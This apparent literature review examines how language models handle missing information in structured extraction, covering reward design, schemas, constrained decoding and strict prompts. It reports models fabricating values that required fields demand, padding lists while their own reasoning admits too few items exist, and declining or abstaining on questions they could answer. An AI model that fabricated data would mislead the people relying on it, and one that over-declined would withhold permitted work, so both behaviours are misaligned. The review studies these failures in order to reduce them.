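Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how a model can come to decline every question. Early in training, a small model gets many questions wrong on every attempt. The groups of answers from which it learns about declining therefore mostly mix wrong answers with "I don't know". In these mixed groups, any reward for "I don't know" that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer is also above the group's average, so the model declines more and more often, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once all its answers to a question are "I don't know", they receive the same reward, and the model has no differences to learn from. In their tests, the three-valued reward made the model decline every question when they trained it on small batches of 64 questions. Larger batches were more stable, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

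KARL's reward for "I don't know" depends on whether any answer in the group is correct. If at least one is, the model can evidently answer the question, so "I don't know" gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is, "I don't know" gets +1.

Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With this reward, a group containing only wrong answers and "I don't know" has no effect, so it can't push the model towards "I don't know". The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question, to turn the remaining wrong answers into "I don't know". When Gao and colleagues used only the simpler reward in the first stage, the model lost its tendency to decline and never recovered it.

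They tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL beat the prompt on both counts. Compared with the fixed three-valued reward, its share of correct answers was 7.8 points higher and its share of wrong answers 5.2 points higher, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The trade-off was much better on biedical questions, with 18.7 points more correct and 5.5 more wrong, and worse for Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, with 14.4 points more correct and 19.1 more wrong. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on every set, but their combined score also penalizes declining too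 often. For a user who minds wrong answers much more than blanks, the fixed reward would sometimes be the better choice.

### Rewards for extraction

These results may not carry over to document extraction. In the question-answering studies, "I don't know" is never the right answer. Pan and colleagues note that all 656 questions in their training set, taken from Wei and colleagues' work, have known answers. In extraction, an answer key can mark a field as absent, so a null can earn the full +1 there and −1 or 0 where the document states a value. There is also no need to estimate what the model knows from a group of attempts. These differences should make null answers easier to train, but only if the key is reliable. If an annotator missed a value and marked the field as absent, the reward trains the model to omit values that the document states.

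The other reason is that the rewards in these studies depend on whether the answer is true. In Wei and colleagues' set-up with retrieved documents, which looks the most like extraction, a model that ignores the documents and remembers the right answer still gets +1. In extraction, that answer is a fabrication. Training with this reward could therefore encourage a model to fill gaps in a document from memory.

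Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, designed rewards for extraction itself. Their task is event extraction, in which a model finds the words in a text that signal an event and the people or things involved, and enters them into a schema for that type of event. They use six rewards:

- Validity: the output has the required format.
- Accuracy: the events and participants match the answer key.
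- Groundedness: each extracted piece of text occurs word for word in the source.
- Over-generation: a penalty applies if the model returns more items than the key contains.
- Coverage: the model gets credit for the share of the key's items that it found.
- Span precision: the extracted text is no longer than it should be.

The groundedness reward needs no answer key, since a program can search the source for each piece of extracted text. A model trained on this reward alone could score well by extracting very little, so the coverage reward encourages it to extract more. Adjali and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale within the group before adding them, so that none dominates.

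Each training prompt includes the schema for the event that the text describes and several schemas for events that do not occur in it, so the model also practices leaving forms empty. Each attempt in a group gets a different selection of these extra schemas. This makes the attempts differ, so training is less likely to stall because every answer in a group gets the same reward.

On seven datasets, EAGER did better than prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and earlier reinforcement learning methods. The task is hard for general models, and GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt, averaged 9.5 out of 100 on F1, a score that combines the share of returned items that are right with the share of right items that are returned. EAGER's improvement comes from all six rewards and the varied schemas together, so these results do not show how much the word-for-word check alone reduces fabrication.

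That check can't catch misplaced values, such as the sign-off in Barali and Paudel's email. Only the accuracy reward can, and it needs an answer key. The check would also reject some correct answers, such as "12" where the report has "twelve weeks", so it works better for fields the model copies than for fields it has to convert or calculate.

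## Does offering a null answer in the prompt or the output format stop the guessing?

Most people who extract data use a model that someone else trained, so they can't change its rewards, but they can allow null answers in the prompt and the schema. With some models, this almost ends the guessing. Others, mainly small ones, still invent values when the schema offers "insufficient evidence" as an answer. A schema with no place for a null can also make an otherwise careful model invent a value every time.

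### Ways to offer a null

The simplest way to offer a null answer is a sentence in the prompt. In *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026) had models turn old German auction catalogues into tables and told them to leave a field as an empty string if the page did not give the value. Such instructions can work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that permission to decline lowered the share of invented citations for every type of question, including those with no correct citation.

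The schema can also offer a null, in one of these ways:

- Optional field: the model may leave the field out of its output.
- Nullable field: the field must appear, but its value can be null.
- Escape value: a closed list of permitted values, which engineers call an enum, includes an entry such as "not reported".

Because a missing field is ambiguous, a nullable field or an escape value is the safer choice.

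The examples that AI companies give developers often include none of these. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* shows how to extract the title, authors, abstract and keywords of a research paper. The schema requires all four and doesn't allow null for any of them, so a model that reads a paper with no abstract has to fill that field with some text or an empty string. The main example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* likewise requires every field it extracts from a customer's email, including the email address. If developers write their schema as a Java class, Anthropic's software marks every field as required, even those they set as optional.

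OpenAI's strict mode, which enforces the schema, has a similar rule. A reply in *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says that strict mode makes the model produce every field, so a field needed only in some records should have a type that allows null. Another thread, *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, quotes an example from OpenAI's documentation in which a field for the unit of temperature has the type "string or null", but its list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both rules, so null is invalid unless the list includes it too.

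### Constrained decoding, token by token

An engineer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. The model can then still break the format, for example by explaining in prose that the document has no answer. Constrained decoding removes that possibility. It works in these steps:

1. Before the model starts to write, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that fixes what can come next at each point in the output.
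2. The model reads the prompt and its output so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as it always does.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, moves to the next point in the grammar and repeats the process until the form is complete.

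*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) traces the technique to Willard and Louf, who in 2023 compiled text patterns into finite-state machines, tables of the moves available from each position. Most major AI companies now offer some form of it, according to *ClaimDB* (2026), a test of whether models can check claims against databases.

Suppose that the form for the trial report has a required field for allocation concealment that accepts only "sealed opaque envelopes", "central allocation" or "none", and the report doesn't mention the subject. Without this restriction, the model would give "not reported" a probability of 90%, and the three listed entries 6%, 3% and 1%. (This treats each entry as a single token.) The software that enforces the list removes the 90% and divides the other probabilities by 0.1, so they become 60%, 30% and 10%. The most likely output is now "sealed opaque envelopes",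 and nothing in the database record shows that the model had put 90% on a different answer.

No output is truthful in this case. Even "none" is wrong, because it means that the trial did not conceal allocation, and the report doesn't include that information. A required yes/no field has the same problem, but in a required text field the model can write "not reported".

Enforcing a schema makes little difference to overall accuracy. When *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) enforced a schema that was already in the prompt, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points across three models. In the auction catalogues, the accuracy score rose by 0.03 for two models and fell by 0.02 for another, but the small models that Zinnen and colleagues ran on their own hardware produced no valid JSON without enforcement. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested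 six models from OpenAI and Google on about 1,200 images. For all six, the share of correct fields was 1.7 to 5.1 points lower with the companies' structured output modes than with a prompt.

The effect on null answers can be much larger, even when the closed list includes a null answer. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small models a user's request and ten software tools, and asked them to name the suitable tool or answer "None", which was correct for half of the 400 items. Lee compared free writing with constrained decoding, which allowed only the ten tools or "None" as answers. The models were three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and each answered in English and in Korean.

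With the closed list, the share of correct "None" answers fell in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly rise in any. The models chose the right tool more often in all six. Stopping the model at the end of its first line, which a closed list also does, caused part of the drop in some cases, because models that couldn't explain themselves sometimes gave no readable answer.

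Lee also measured how much probability the models had put on blocked tokens. This amount strongly predicted whether the constraint would lose a correct answer, but only when it was above about 48%. The trial example, with 90% blocked, would be far above that level. Lee studied tool choice rather than extraction, but picking from a closed list that includes "not reported" is the same kind of choice.

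### The same question in three formats

*PhantomFill* tests directly whether the output format makes a model fabricate. Its author, Rana Muhammad Usman, wrote inputs that did not contain the answer to the question. The main set has 40 social media posts that give response counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. Usman asked each model how people had reacted. Any stated reaction was a fabrication, so a program could score the outputs without an answer key.

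Each of thirteen models received the same post and question in three formats:

- Prose: an answer of two to four sentences.
- Schema with an escape value: every field accepts either "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- Schema with required fields: the model must choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quotation, and no field accepts a null.

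The prompt contained the schema, but the software did not enforce it in this part of the study. Another language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. The table gives the percentage of trials with a fabrication.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape value | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
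| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. In prose, it said that it had no replies to work from in 39 of 40 trials. With the escape value, it never fabricated. With required fields, it fabricated every time, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given. It could have broken the format instead, as two of the Claude models did.

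The nine open-weight models, from Gemma 4 26B down, mostly ignored the escape value. Six never used it, but Gemma 4 26B, the main exception, used it in 40% of trials, so Usman's summary that all nine ignored it is slightly too strong. The format was not the main cause of fabrication for most of these models, because eight of the nine also fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers. They probably treated thousands of likes as evidence of what people thought, and so had no reason to report that evidence was missing.

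Usman then repeated the test with constrained decoding on five of the open-weight models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In 203 trials, no model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Some models did use it for a fourth field, the level of controversy, 12 times in total, so they were able to produce it. In a typical case, a model called the reaction positive, listed three themes and made up a quotation, then entered "insufficient_evidence" for controversy.

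### Refusals, overruled instructions and text fields

The Claude models differed widely when fields were required. Haiku, the smallest, declined every time and explained in prose why it could not fill in the form. Opus declined in most trials, while Sonnet invented values in 90% of trials. The refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON treats them as a crash. Anthropic's constrained decoding would presumably block a prose refusal, but *PhantomFill* did not test how the Claude models behave under it.

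The second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets that gave details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but included a note saying that nobody had transcribed the call. All three Claude models fabricated nothing in any format, while GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials across the three formats. When the ticket included the transcript, all four models filled in every required field correctly, so they were not simply refusing everything. Sonnet's rate fell from 90% on the first set to 0% on this one, which shows that a fabrication rate from one kind of document may not apply to another.

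The risk of invention in the tickets also varied by field. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, which it had to choose from a closed list, in 20 of 20 trials, usually inferring frustration from the priority and the earlier contacts. It invented a quotation in none of the trials, because it could write "no quote available" in that text field. The list of complaints, which had a minimum length, contained inventions in 3 of 20 trials. A text field therefore lets a careful model report that information is missing, but anyone who later counts the filled fields will have to treat "no quote available" as a null.

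Telling a model to admit when data is missing may not stop it from guessing if the schema requires a value in every field. Usman added a system instruction that forbade the models to infer sentiment and told them to say when they had no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task, where the models answered in prose, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the open-weight models, which still fabricated in every trial. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it violated the schema and returned null in every field. Each model had only 10 trials, but four models fabricating in all of them is still a strong result.

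### Lists with a minimum length

Most real documents contain part of what a form asks for, unlike Usman's inputs, which contain nothing that could answer the question. Barali and Paudel studied this situation using the 558 real documents that the "Thanks, Alan" example came from, including emails, receipts, job adverts and meeting transcripts. Each document contained between zero and six true items, and the models had to list them under a schema that asked for at least one, three or five.

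When the schema in the prompt set a minimum number of items larger than the true count, the share of lists with too many items rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. Many of the original 34.5% were ordinary extraction errors. Among lists that were exactly right without a minimum, 35.2% became too long when the schema set one. The minimum did not lengthen the lists when the documents already held enough items, so the models were adding items to reach the stated number.

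The table shows the effect of each change in the request. The middle column covers documents that held fewer items than the three or five requested. The last column covers 105 documents that held no true item, though the schema or prompt called for one. All figures are averages over eight open-weight models.

| Request | Lists with too many items | Empty documents with at least one item listed |
|---|---|---|
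| No number stated | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum in the schema, plus "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| "Up to" a number, in the prompt | 42.7% | 43.7% |
| "Exactly" a number, in the prompt | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Enforced minimum, plus an "N/A" option | 51.0% | 30.0% |

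The "fewer is fine" line is an instruction to list all the available items if the document has fewer than the number requested. On average, it reversed the whole effect of requesting a minimum number, but the share of true items that the models missed rose from 17.0% with no number to 24.3% with the line. Four of the larger models that Barali and Paudel ran through cloud services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still returned longer lists with the line than with no number.

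An enforced minimum makes padding almost certain, because the software prevents the model from ending the list early. The "N/A" option gives the model a truthful way to fill the spare places, and it cut padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models barely used it and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. The option worked better for empty documents with a minimum of one, where it cut the rate from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the rate when no number was given. This case matters more in practice, because 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas required at least one entry in some list of text or records, and only 0.3% required two or more.

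The most harmful step was an automatic retry. Many software libraries check a model's output against the schema and send it back with an error message if it fails. Barali and Paudel did this with every list shorter than the minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of those lists had too many items before the retry and 69.0% had too many after it. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the short lists had been correct, but the error message required longer ones. The experiment did not test a retry message that also allowed fewer items.

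Letting a model reason before it answers did not help either. When the schema set a minimum list length, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81% to 83% of its lists with reasoning on, compared with 43% to 47% with it off. In almost nine out of ten padded cases, the reasoning text included a statement that the document held too few items.

Models that padded their lists were following the schema, which asked for three items. But the prompt asked for all the requests in the email, and when there were fewer than three, a list couldn't obey both without false entries. Barali and Paudel decided in advance that the prompt should take priority, because someone writes a schema once for a whole collection, before seeing the documents. The measured change in length doesn't depend on that decision, though calling it an error does. Either way, the padded list is worse for someone using the data, since a short list is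 at least true. Checking that each entry occurs in the document is not enough, because about half of the extra entries pass.

### Where the two studies differ

*PhantomFill* found that open-weight models almost never use an escape value, whereas *Padding to k* found that "N/A" reduced padding for all eight models it tested. Several differences could explain this. Most of the open-weight models in *PhantomFill* were smaller or older than the models in *Padding to k*. *Padding to k* also told the model in the prompt to use "N/A" if the information was not available, while *PhantomFill* describes offering the escape value through the schema. A document with one real request may also make it easier to see that there is no second one. No test separates these explanations.

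The studies also differ in the strength of their evidence. *PhantomFill* has a single author and uses artificial inputs, with 40 trials in most cells of its main table. A result of 0 in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. But every filled field must be invented, so errors in an answer key can't explain a change from 2% to 100%. The paper shows that a format can make a model fabricate, but not how often this happens with ordinary documents.

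Barali and Paudel fixed their hypotheses and main analyses in a public plan before the full experiment, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. Their answer key was also fairly reliable. When each of them counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the key, one matched it in 35 documents and the other in 38. However, they tested lists in which each item is a single piece of text, not single-value fields such as a start date, and they tested no closed models, which are available only through the company that makes them. In Usman's tickets, GPT-5.5 rarely invented entries to fill a list, so closed models may do this less.

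Neither study covers the newest closed models. Anthropic's documentation for structured outputs lists several that came after those in *PhantomFill*, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Models differ so much that a newer one may not behave like its predecessor. *SilentProbe* (2026) shows a similar spread in a related task, where twelve models filled in the settings for a request to a real online service. With all twenty settings available, two models in every call filled in a setting whose value they could not have known, such as a code marking a place in earlier results, while five others never did.

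### The line between "no" and "not reported"

Offering a null answer adds a choice that models may make inconsistently. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used three prompts to ask for the same 17 facts about each hospital patient: one in ordinary prose, one that told the model to quote the evidence first, and a questionnaire. Each answer had to be "yes", "no" or "not_documented".

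Murin measured agreement between the prompts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.69 with a small version of GPT-5.4 and 0.68 with the full model. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" and "not_documented" into one answer. The answers therefore mostly agreed across prompts on whether a note recorded something, but not on whether the note ruled it out or didn't mention it.

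The questionnaire prompt tended to disagree with the other two, for instance by answering "no" about cognitive impairment where they answered "not_documented". After an automated procedure rewrote it, such disagreements fell from 547 to 75. There was no human answer key, so the result does not show whether accuracy also improved.

### A poor schema and a better one

In the ten-field example, the model invented values for allocation concealment and the funding source. A schema like this one would encourage both errors:

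```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "allocation_concealment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["sealed opaque envelopes", "central allocation", "none"]
    },
    "funding_source": {
      "type": "string"
    }
  },
  "required": ["allocation_concealment", "funding_source"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The closed list has no truthful entry for a report that doesn't mention concealment. It also has none for a trial that used a different method, so the model would have to return a wrong value there. The funding field accepts any text, and nothing tells the model what to write if the report names no funder. A better version gives each case an answer:

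```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "allocation_concealment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["sealed opaque envelopes", "central allocation",
               "other method", "none", "not reported", "cannot tell"],
      "description": "Method stated in the report. Use 'none' only if the report says that allocation was not concealed. Use 'not reported' if it does not mention concealment, and 'cannot tell' if it does but the method is unclear."
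    },
    "funding_source": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Funder named in the report. Use null if the report names no funder. Do not infer one from the drug or the authors' employers."
    }
  },
  "required": ["allocation_concealment", "funding_source"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Both fields are still required, so the model must give an explicit answer for each, and a missing field can't be mistaken for a null. The descriptions distinguish "none" from "not reported", the distinction that caused most of the disagreement between Murin's prompts. The funding field has no closed list, so null is valid without a further entry, but it could mean either "not reported" or "cannot tell". If that difference matters, the schema needs a second field to record it.

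Lists in a schema should have no minimum length if the document decides how many items there are. If the software needs a minimum, the prompt should say that fewer items are fine. A retry message should state that a null or a short list is acceptable, not just repeat the rule that the output broke. Leaving out fields that the documents almost never contain is also sensible. In *SilentProbe*, cutting the form from twenty settings to the three relevant ones stopped models from filling in values they could not know.

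These changes make a truthful answer possible, but a small model may still not give it. Usman therefore recommends measuring how often a particular model uses the escape value before relying on it. A team can do this with a few dozen of its own documents in which people have confirmed that a field is blank. The test set should also include documents that state the value, because a model given a "not reported" option may start to use it for those too.

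## How many real facts are lost when a model is told not to make things up?

In the most direct test, three models lost almost none of the stated facts when given a strict instruction not to make things up. Another model lost about one in 16 of the facts it had found without the instruction, and nearly one in five when the text filled its context window, the most text a model can take in one call.

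### Facts planted in Balzac's novels

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts in Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about 2 million tokens long. No model could have learned these facts in training, so it had to find them in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili condensed the novels to fill between 10% and 100% of each model's context window, and put the facts in one paragraph at ten different depths. Each time, the model answered 30 questions in a single reply. There were three types of question:

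- Literal extraction: the text states the answer.
- Inference: the answer follows from one or more stated facts.
- Faithfulness: the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should not invent one.

Both prompts told the model that if the story did not state the answer, it should give the most logical answer that clearly followed from the text. The strict prompt added that if the text did not imply an answer either, the model should write "Not mentioned in the text or story", and it ended with "Don't make it up". Because only the strict prompt had a null answer and a ban on guessing, the experiment can't separate their effects.

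Each cell in the table gives the percentage with the standard prompt, then with the strict one.

| Model | Text length | Literal extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | average | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | full | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | average | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | full | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
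| Claude-4.5-haiku | average | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | full | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | average | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | full | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 86.9 |

The strict prompt changed almost nothing for Gemini and Claude. Claude missed about a fifth of the stated facts with either prompt, so the strict prompt did not cause those omissions. DeepSeek invented fewer answers and lost few additional facts. ChatGPT-5-mini improved the most on faithfulness but also lost the most facts, mainly from the middle or later part of a text that filled more than 60% of its context window.

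A model that declined every question, as some small models learned to do in training, would score 100% on faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that declining to answer explains much of ChatGPT-5-mini's improvement, but its averages suggest that it declined selectively. The strict prompt removed 61% of its fabrications (15.7 of 25.9 per 100 questions) but only 6% of its correct literal answers. At full length, it removed 63% of the fabrications and 19% of the correct answers, so the model was still selective, but less so.

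### Facts scattered through the text

Real documents rarely keep all their facts in one paragraph. In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili kept the text at full length and spread ten fact sentences through it in nine patterns, such as evenly, near the two ends or bunched in the middle. The table totals the results across all nine patterns, which gives 90 questions of each type.

| Model | Stated facts found | Absent answers not invented |
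|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 73 → 73 | 85 → 89 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 65 → 44 | 63 → 82 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 31 → 28 | 75 → 84 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 88 → 80 | 86 → 89 |

DeepSeek had lost almost no facts when they were grouped together, but now it lost eight and avoided only three fabrications. With the strict prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini went from finding 60% of the facts to finding none in two patterns, with perfect faithfulness, which are the scores a model would get by answering "not mentioned" to everything. In a third pattern it found none with either prompt, so the strict wording can't be the cause there.

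These numbers are small, and the answers are not independent. Each pattern had one reply per prompt, and a single bad reply can get all ten facts wrong. The averages in the main experiment come from 100 replies per prompt, but apparently to the same 30 questions.

GPT-5-mini, which the study also tested under the name ChatGPT-5-mini, graded the answers. A person checked 60 of its grades and agreed with 59. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would do at least that well about one time in five.

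Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tried only one strict wording. They expect a softer one to lose fewer facts and allow more fabrications, but did not test this. Wording probably matters, because Murin's three prompts for hospital notes often led to different answers on whether something was "no" or "not documented". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also think models would do worse on contracts or medical records, which have tables and technical terms that novels lack.

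### When the strict prompt pays

Whether ChatGPT-5-mini's trade is a good one depends on how many fields are absent and how much harm each error does. Suppose that a share *a* of the fields is absent, and that a fabrication costs *c* times as much as an omission. Across all text lengths, the strict prompt prevents 15.7 fabrications per 100 absent fields and causes 6.1 omissions per 100 stated fields. It pays when

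*a* × 15.7*c* > (1 − *a*) × 6.1, or *a* > 6.1/(6.1 + 15.7*c*).

This break-even point is calculated from the published scores; Ebrahimzadeh and Salili do not report it. If fabrications and omissions are equally harmful, the strict prompt is better when more than 28% of the fields are absent. If a fabrication is five times as harmful as an omission, the threshold falls to 7%. At full length, the strict prompt prevents 17 fabrications and causes 17 omissions, so the thresholds rise to 50% and 17%.

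Real forms fall on both sides of these thresholds. In the papers on machine-learning datasets that Arda and colleagues annotated, 27.7% of the fields had no value, just under the 28% break-even. The share was 11.9% for core fields, such as the dataset's name and creator, and 35.6% for fields on responsible use, such as how people collected the data. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asks 41 types of question about commercial contracts, and 70% of its 4,128 pairs of contract and question had no relevant clause.

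The table applies the formula in reverse to show how many times worse a fabrication must be than an omission for the strict prompt to be worth using.

| Documents | Absent fields | All text lengths | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset papers, core fields | 11.9% | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| LlamaIndex's scanned forms | 16% | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Dataset papers, all fields | 27.7% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Dataset papers, responsible-use fields | 35.6% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
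| Contracts | 70% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Sensor papers | 79% | 0.10 | 0.27 |

For the dataset papers, it may make sense to add the strict instruction only to the responsible-use fields. But the table assumes that ChatGPT-5-mini would respond to these documents as it did to Balzac, which nobody has tested. Other models would need their own figures. If a missed fact and an invented one are considered equally bad, DeepSeek's threshold is 13% when the facts are together and 73% when they are scattered, though the second figure is based on only eleven changed answers.

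### The cost of an omission

The right value of *c* depends largely on who checks the output. As in the bowel disease study, a link to the source lets a reader catch an invented value but not a missing one. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) describes this problem for clinical tools in general. If people check every extracted value against its source, fabrications are easy to remove and *c* may be below 1. If the values go straight into a database, a fabrication may be the worse error, because a blank is easier to notice than an invented value.

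Liu and colleagues warn that overlooking a clause in contract review may have serious consequences. Suppose that missing a real clause is ten times as bad as giving a lawyer a wrong one to dismiss. The strict prompt would then be worth using only if more than 80% of the answers were absent, and here 70% are.

A strict prompt also helps little when a model seldom fabricates. In the first run of the sepsis study by Oami and colleagues, which used an ordinary prompt, 19 answers were fabrications and about 1,720 were correct. A stricter prompt that turned 1.1% of the correct answers into nulls would lose 19 real values, as many as the fabrications it could at most prevent. If a fabrication does five times as much harm as an omission, the prompt could lose up to 5.5% of correct answers before doing more harm than good, which is still less than the 6.3% that ChatGPT-5-mini lost in the Balzac test.

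### Over-cautious answers in other tests

Liu and colleagues gave 19 models whole contracts and told them to return the relevant sentences or the null answer, "no related clause". They measured how often a model gave the null answer when a clause existed. They didn't report how often a model returned text when there was no clause, but that rate can be estimated from two accuracy scores they published, F1 and F2, and the share of questions with a clause.

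| Model | Clause exists, model answers "no related clause" | No clause exists, model returns text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | about 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | about 6% |

All four models had the same instructions, and the ones that missed fewer clauses returned more text that did not answer the question. The small model Gemma 3 4B never wrongly reported that a clause was absent, but it returned text for roughly 85% of the questions where the document had no matching clause. A lawyer who reads every result may prefer Gemini's errors to Qwen's.

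Offering a null answer can cause omissions even when the prompt doesn't forbid guessing. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence containing a "magic number" in a book and asked models to find it, in 26 languages. The number was always there, but adding one sentence that told the models to answer "none" if no such number existed cut accuracy by 32% when the text was 128,000 tokens long. OpenAI's o3-mini-high was especially likely to answer "none" wrongly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. But telling models that "fewer is fine" had a similar effect in Barali and Paudel's lists, where it made them miss more true items.

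Recent models differ even more in how readily they decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained in 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate for all eight, but the increase was statistically clear for only two. Most abstentions therefore had little to do with whether a correct answer was available. A model that abstains this often could also leave many fields blank in extraction even when the document states their values, though extraction is a different task from multiple choice.

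A model's behaviour in one test is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber gave models long texts containing misleading sentences related to the question's topic. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave confident wrong ones. In the Balzac test, by contrast, the GPT model declined too often, and the strict prompt hardly changed the small Claude model's behaviour.

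Models can also decline too rarely even when told to be careful. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), Claude models filled in a heart-procedure registry from hospital records, with instructions to answer when confident and decline when not. They declined only 43 of 4,214 questions (1%) and got 9% wrong. On questions about when events happened, they averaged 62% accuracy and declined 4.9%. The study had no version without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. Even if all 43 refusals were mistakes, the models lost far fewer correct answers by declining than by giving wrong values.

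## Does giving the model less text make extraction more faithful?

Giving the model less text sometimes makes extraction more faithful. Models find fewer facts as their input grows, and most also invent slightly more. But any method of shortening the text can discard the passage that states a value, and reading a long document in pieces gives a model many more chances to fabricate a value. Shorter inputs clearly help with long lists, where a single call tends to stop early. The evidence that they help is weaker for forms with a few single values.

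### Accuracy from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran 35 open-weight models on 172 billion tokens of text. The test method, RIKER, starts from the answers. Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. A program can therefore score every reply without human annotators or a second model as judge. There are three kinds of question:

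- Single-document questions ask for a fact that one document states.
- Aggregation questions require the model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents.
- Probe questions ask about an entity that appears in no document, or about an optional field that a particular document leaves out.

The fabrication rate is the share of probe questions the model got wrong. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The table gives each model's scores at the temperature where its overall accuracy was highest, and a user would not know that temperature in advance.

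| Model | Accuracy at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens | Fabrication at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 / 87.9 / 82.7 | 7.0 / 8.0 / 11.2 |
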